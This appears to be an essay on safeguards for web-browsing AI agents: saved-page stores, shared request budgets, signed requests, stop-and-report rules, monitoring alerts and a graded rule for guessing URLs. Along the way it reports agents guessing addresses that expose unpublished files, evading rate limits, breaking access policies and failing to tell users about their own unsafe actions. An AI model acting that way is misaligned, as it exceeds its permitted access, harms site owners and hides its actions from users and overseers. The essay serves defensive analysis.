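An operator can cut agents off from the live web and give them saved pages instead. When an agent requests an address, it receives the stored copy, or an error if there isn't one, and the request never reaches the site. OpenAI did this in the research environments involved after the 2026 incidents, according to the apology that Smalley and Greig quote.

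An agent that can read only from a store of saved pages can't guess addresses on live sites, run commands on a statistics portal or overload a government server, because it can't contact any of them. This protection depends on the store never fetching a missing page on demand, since that would pass the agent's guess on to the real site. The store may also contain exposed files that a crawler collected earlier, and an agent could still find one of those by guessing.

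Saved pages go out of date, but this matters little in training. Gibson quotes OpenAI as saying that its models should answer research questions from published statistics, and last month's copy of a published table is usually recent enough for that. Saved pages also let a developer repeat a test under the same conditions.

The approach works badly for interactive sites. The Medicare portal builds its tables on request, so the figure on skin medicines may never have appeared on a page that a crawler could save. A developer would have to drop questions that depend on these tables or ask the agency for the data. The approach also doesn't work for a customer who wants today's train times, because that requires the live web.

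### A shared budget for requests and failed guesses

Anthropic lets developers cap how many pages Claude may fetch in one request to its service, but sets no default cap. Even with a cap of ten, 20,000 agents that each fetch ten pages from one site send it 200,000 requests, about as many as the US Department of Education received in a day.

To prevent that, an operator could route all its agents' web traffic through one gateway that keeps two counts for each site. One would cover all requests, and the other only failed guesses, meaning addresses that a model made up and that led nowhere. Following a broken link on the site's own page wouldn't count as a failed guess. When either count reached its limit, the gateway would stop sending requests to that site for the rest of the day. It should count requests to a site's main address and its test copies together.

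A limit on failed guesses is much stricter when all of an operator's agents share it. In the statistics office example, 12 of the 72 possible names lead to reports and 60 don't. If the operator allows five failed guesses in total, its agents will find about one report on average before they have to stop. If it allows five for each of 100 agents, the limit is 500 failed guesses, which is more than enough to try every name. If the agents share what they learn, they will find all 12 reports.

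The budget doesn't stop an agent whose first guess is right. It can also be unfair, since one customer's agent may use up the day's guesses before another customer has asked anything. The limit on total requests would also need to vary by site, because an encyclopedia's site can handle far more traffic than a town council's.

### Taking no for an answer

An agent that receives a 403 or meets a login page could stop trying to get that data from the site. The gateway would record the refusal and block further attempts there, whether they used another spelling of the address or another type of request. The agent could still look for the data elsewhere or ask the user to log in. If it hits a rate limit, it need only wait for the time the site specifies and then continue more slowly.

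Agents don't do this reliably. When Jha and colleagues had a site return a "too many requests" response, agents made medium- or high-severity attempts to get around the limit in 44 of 72 runs.

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with dead links, logins, rate limits and other barriers. Its 855 tasks came with a policy that the agents had to work out for themselves. The policy barred them from solving CAPTCHAs, extracting text from behind a paywall, opening paths that robots.txt disallows and disguising what they were. Average success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them.

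Little of that drop comes from obeying refusals, because the researchers counted an honest report of failure as a success when no permitted source existed. The agents often accepted look-alike pages, kept retrying or broke the policy, and they seldom asked the user for help.

Liu and colleagues count an archived copy as a legitimate alternative to a blocked page. That seems right for a page that has moved, but it is a poor rule for a file that the owner exposed by mistake and has just taken down.

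Even a well-behaved agent will miss some public pages if it honours refusals, because some sites block all automated visitors. The user can open those pages personally. A more basic problem is that a server doesn't refuse requests for an exposed file, so this rule doesn't protect the files that most need it.

### Saying whose agent it is

Signed requests would give site owners better evidence of who sent them than the timing, targets and unverified tags that researchers relied on in 2026. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, works roughly as follows:

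1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to add a signature to each request.
3. The site checks the signature with the published key.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the owner knows which operator sent the request. The owner can then apply one rate limit to all of that operator's agents, however many IP addresses they use, and can complain to a named company.

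A signature doesn't stop an agent from guessing an address or show the owner whether it guessed. The signature is also lost when the agent goes through an outside scanning service. Operators have a reason not to sign, because a site that can recognise an agent can block it, perhaps to protect a competing product, while an anonymous agent may get in. Voluntary signing will therefore work best on sites that give signed agents something in return, such as a higher rate limit. The signature should identify the operator and not the user, who may not want a medical site to know who is asking.

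### Stopping when a file looks unpublished

Sometimes the agent learns what a file is only by opening it. The page might be marked "embargoed until 15 November", or the file might turn out to be a list of patients. By then the server has sent a copy and no rule can undo the access, but the operator can still limit what happens next.

The agent should stop reading the file and request nothing else from the same folder. Its software should delete the contents from the agent's working memory and from any logs that could later become training data, but keep the address, the time and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The owner can compare this hash with that of its own copy to confirm which version the agent retrieved, so the operator doesn't have to keep the file.

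Someone at the operator then needs to tell the owner, even if the law doesn't require it, because an owner who doesn't know a file is exposed can't secure it. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* reports that two of the three companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. Many sites list a security contact in a security.txt file, but after what happened to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, a serious case warrants a phone call as well.

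The agent's software should create the report automatically, since the agent may not mention the problem. Jha and colleagues found that agents failed to tell the user about their unsafe behaviour in half of the observed cases.

The weak part is recognizing which files have not been released. Governments publish plenty of documents marked "draft" to invite comments, while an early set of statistics may look exactly like the final one. An agent that stops at every draft will be irritating, and staff will have to read a lot of pointless reports.

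### Watching the agents while they work

Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI's staff can now stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI said in its apology that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff.

An operator could set an alert for any request to an address that the agent neither received nor found. The operator only needs to compare the requested address with the text the agent has already seen, which a site owner can't do. Some alerts will be harmless, such as those raised when an agent builds an address by following a data service's instructions.

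The number of alerts depends on how many tasks the agents run. If they enumerate in 40 out of 10,000 tasks, as in the earlier example of the company that ignored a warning, one engineer can look at each case. At the same rate, ten million tasks would produce 40,000 cases, and the company would need software to sort them.

People also respond slowly. The agents at the Department of Education averaged more than two requests a second, so they would have made nearly 1,400 requests in the time it took someone to answer an alert ten minutes later. It makes more sense for software to pause the agent immediately and for a person to decide later whether it may continue.

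### One table, three days early

Suppose that on 12 November a user asks an agent for the number of tourists who arrived in the third quarter. The statistics office has already uploaded the table with that figure but will not publish it until 15 November.

1. The agent opens the office's tourism page and finds a link ending in arrivals-2026-q2.csv.
2. It searches for the third-quarter table and finds nothing.
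3. It changes q2 to q3 and requests the new address.
4. The server sends the file.
5. The agent gives the user the figure.

The table below also shows what happens on 22 November, if the office has published the figures but forgotten to add the link.

| Safeguard | 12 November, before release | 22 November, link forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's address rule | Stops step 3 | Stops step 3, though the user could type the address |
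| OpenAI's index check | Sends the agent elsewhere or asks the user | Same, unless the crawler has found the file |
| Saved pages only | No copy, so step 4 fails | Same, unless the crawler has found the file |
| Shared budget | No effect, as the first guess is right | No effect |
| Treating refusals as final | No effect, as the server doesn't refuse | No effect |
| Signed requests | Shows the office whose agent took the file | Same |
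| Stop and report | Prevents step 5 if the agent recognises an early file | Lets the agent answer |
| Alert on made-up addresses | Can pause the agent at step 3 | Raises a false alarm |

On 12 November, the best answer is that the figures come out in three days. The agent could have learned this at step 2 by looking for the office's release calendar. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that asked the user something before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not be the cause, since a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. But here a question would also have let the user say that next week was soon enough.

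### Should agents ever guess?

An agent that is never allowed to edit an address is less useful than a person with the same browser. People edit addresses all the time, and the public sometimes benefits, as it did when a user reported SERGIC's exposed documents and a journalist reported First American's. In the more ordinary case of the forgotten link, a helpful librarian would try q3 in the address, find the published table and save time.

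The best reply is that scale matters. Suppose an operator's agents handle ten million tasks a day and one task in a thousand leads to a single guess. The agents then make 10,000 guesses a day, many at addresses nobody would otherwise have tried. Each guess may be as innocent as the librarian's, but over many guesses the agents will find exposed files that had been safe only because nobody was looking.

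Agents also lack the judgement that makes a journalist's guess defensible. A journalist who opens a budget early decides whether to read on and what to publish, and can explain those decisions to an editor or a court. An agent may just put a figure from the budget in its answer, and the user may never learn that it was secret. The best model in the study by Caldwell and colleagues did keep to the rules in 87% of runs, even though that meant failing the task, but an operator with millions of runs can't rely on that rate.

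Anthropic's rule already lets an agent open an address that its user has typed, so journalists don't need agents to guess addresses on their own initiative. That way, a person knowingly decides which addresses to try. A company that wants to find exposed files and warn their owners could also do this openly, as a security project with people checking the results.

### A graded rule

A total ban blocks the librarian's guess, while a free hand exposes the patient list. An operator could instead let the kind of address decide:

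| Kind of address | Example | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given or found | A link on the page | Open it |
| Built from the owner's instructions | A documented data service that takes a year and a region | Open it, within the shared budget |
| Next in a published series, after the release date | The tourism table on 22 November | Guess, up to three times per site per day across all the operator's agents |
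| Next in a published series, with no known release date | The same table if the office has no calendar | Ask the user first |
| Next in a published series, before the release date | The tourism table on 12 November | Wait |
| A person's record, a backup, a settings file or a test site | Someone else's invoice | Leave it alone unless the owner has agreed |

A refusal would override every row, and an agent that opened something unpublished would still have to stop and report it. In training and testing, where no user is waiting for an answer, agents would work from saved pages and would not guess addresses on live sites.

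This rule would have stopped the requests for Git files and backups at Climate Reanalyzer, but it relies on software to sort addresses correctly. The software could confuse an invoice with a monthly report, since both addresses can end in a number. Nova Scotia's freedom of information site looked like a published series, yet about 250 of its 7,000 documents were private. Three random guesses there would have had roughly a 10% chance of opening at least one private document, which is much better than downloading all 250 but still not safe.

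Asking the user is also a limited safeguard. A user can't give permission on the file owner's behalf, and may have no more information than the agent about whether a table has been published. If the agent asks often, users will approve its requests without reading them.

The shared limit covers only one company. Twenty operators allowed three guesses a day each could make 60 at the same site, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can leave the limit out. Outsiders would also have to trust each operator to count honestly. Signed requests would help, because site owners could compare the operator's count with their own logs.
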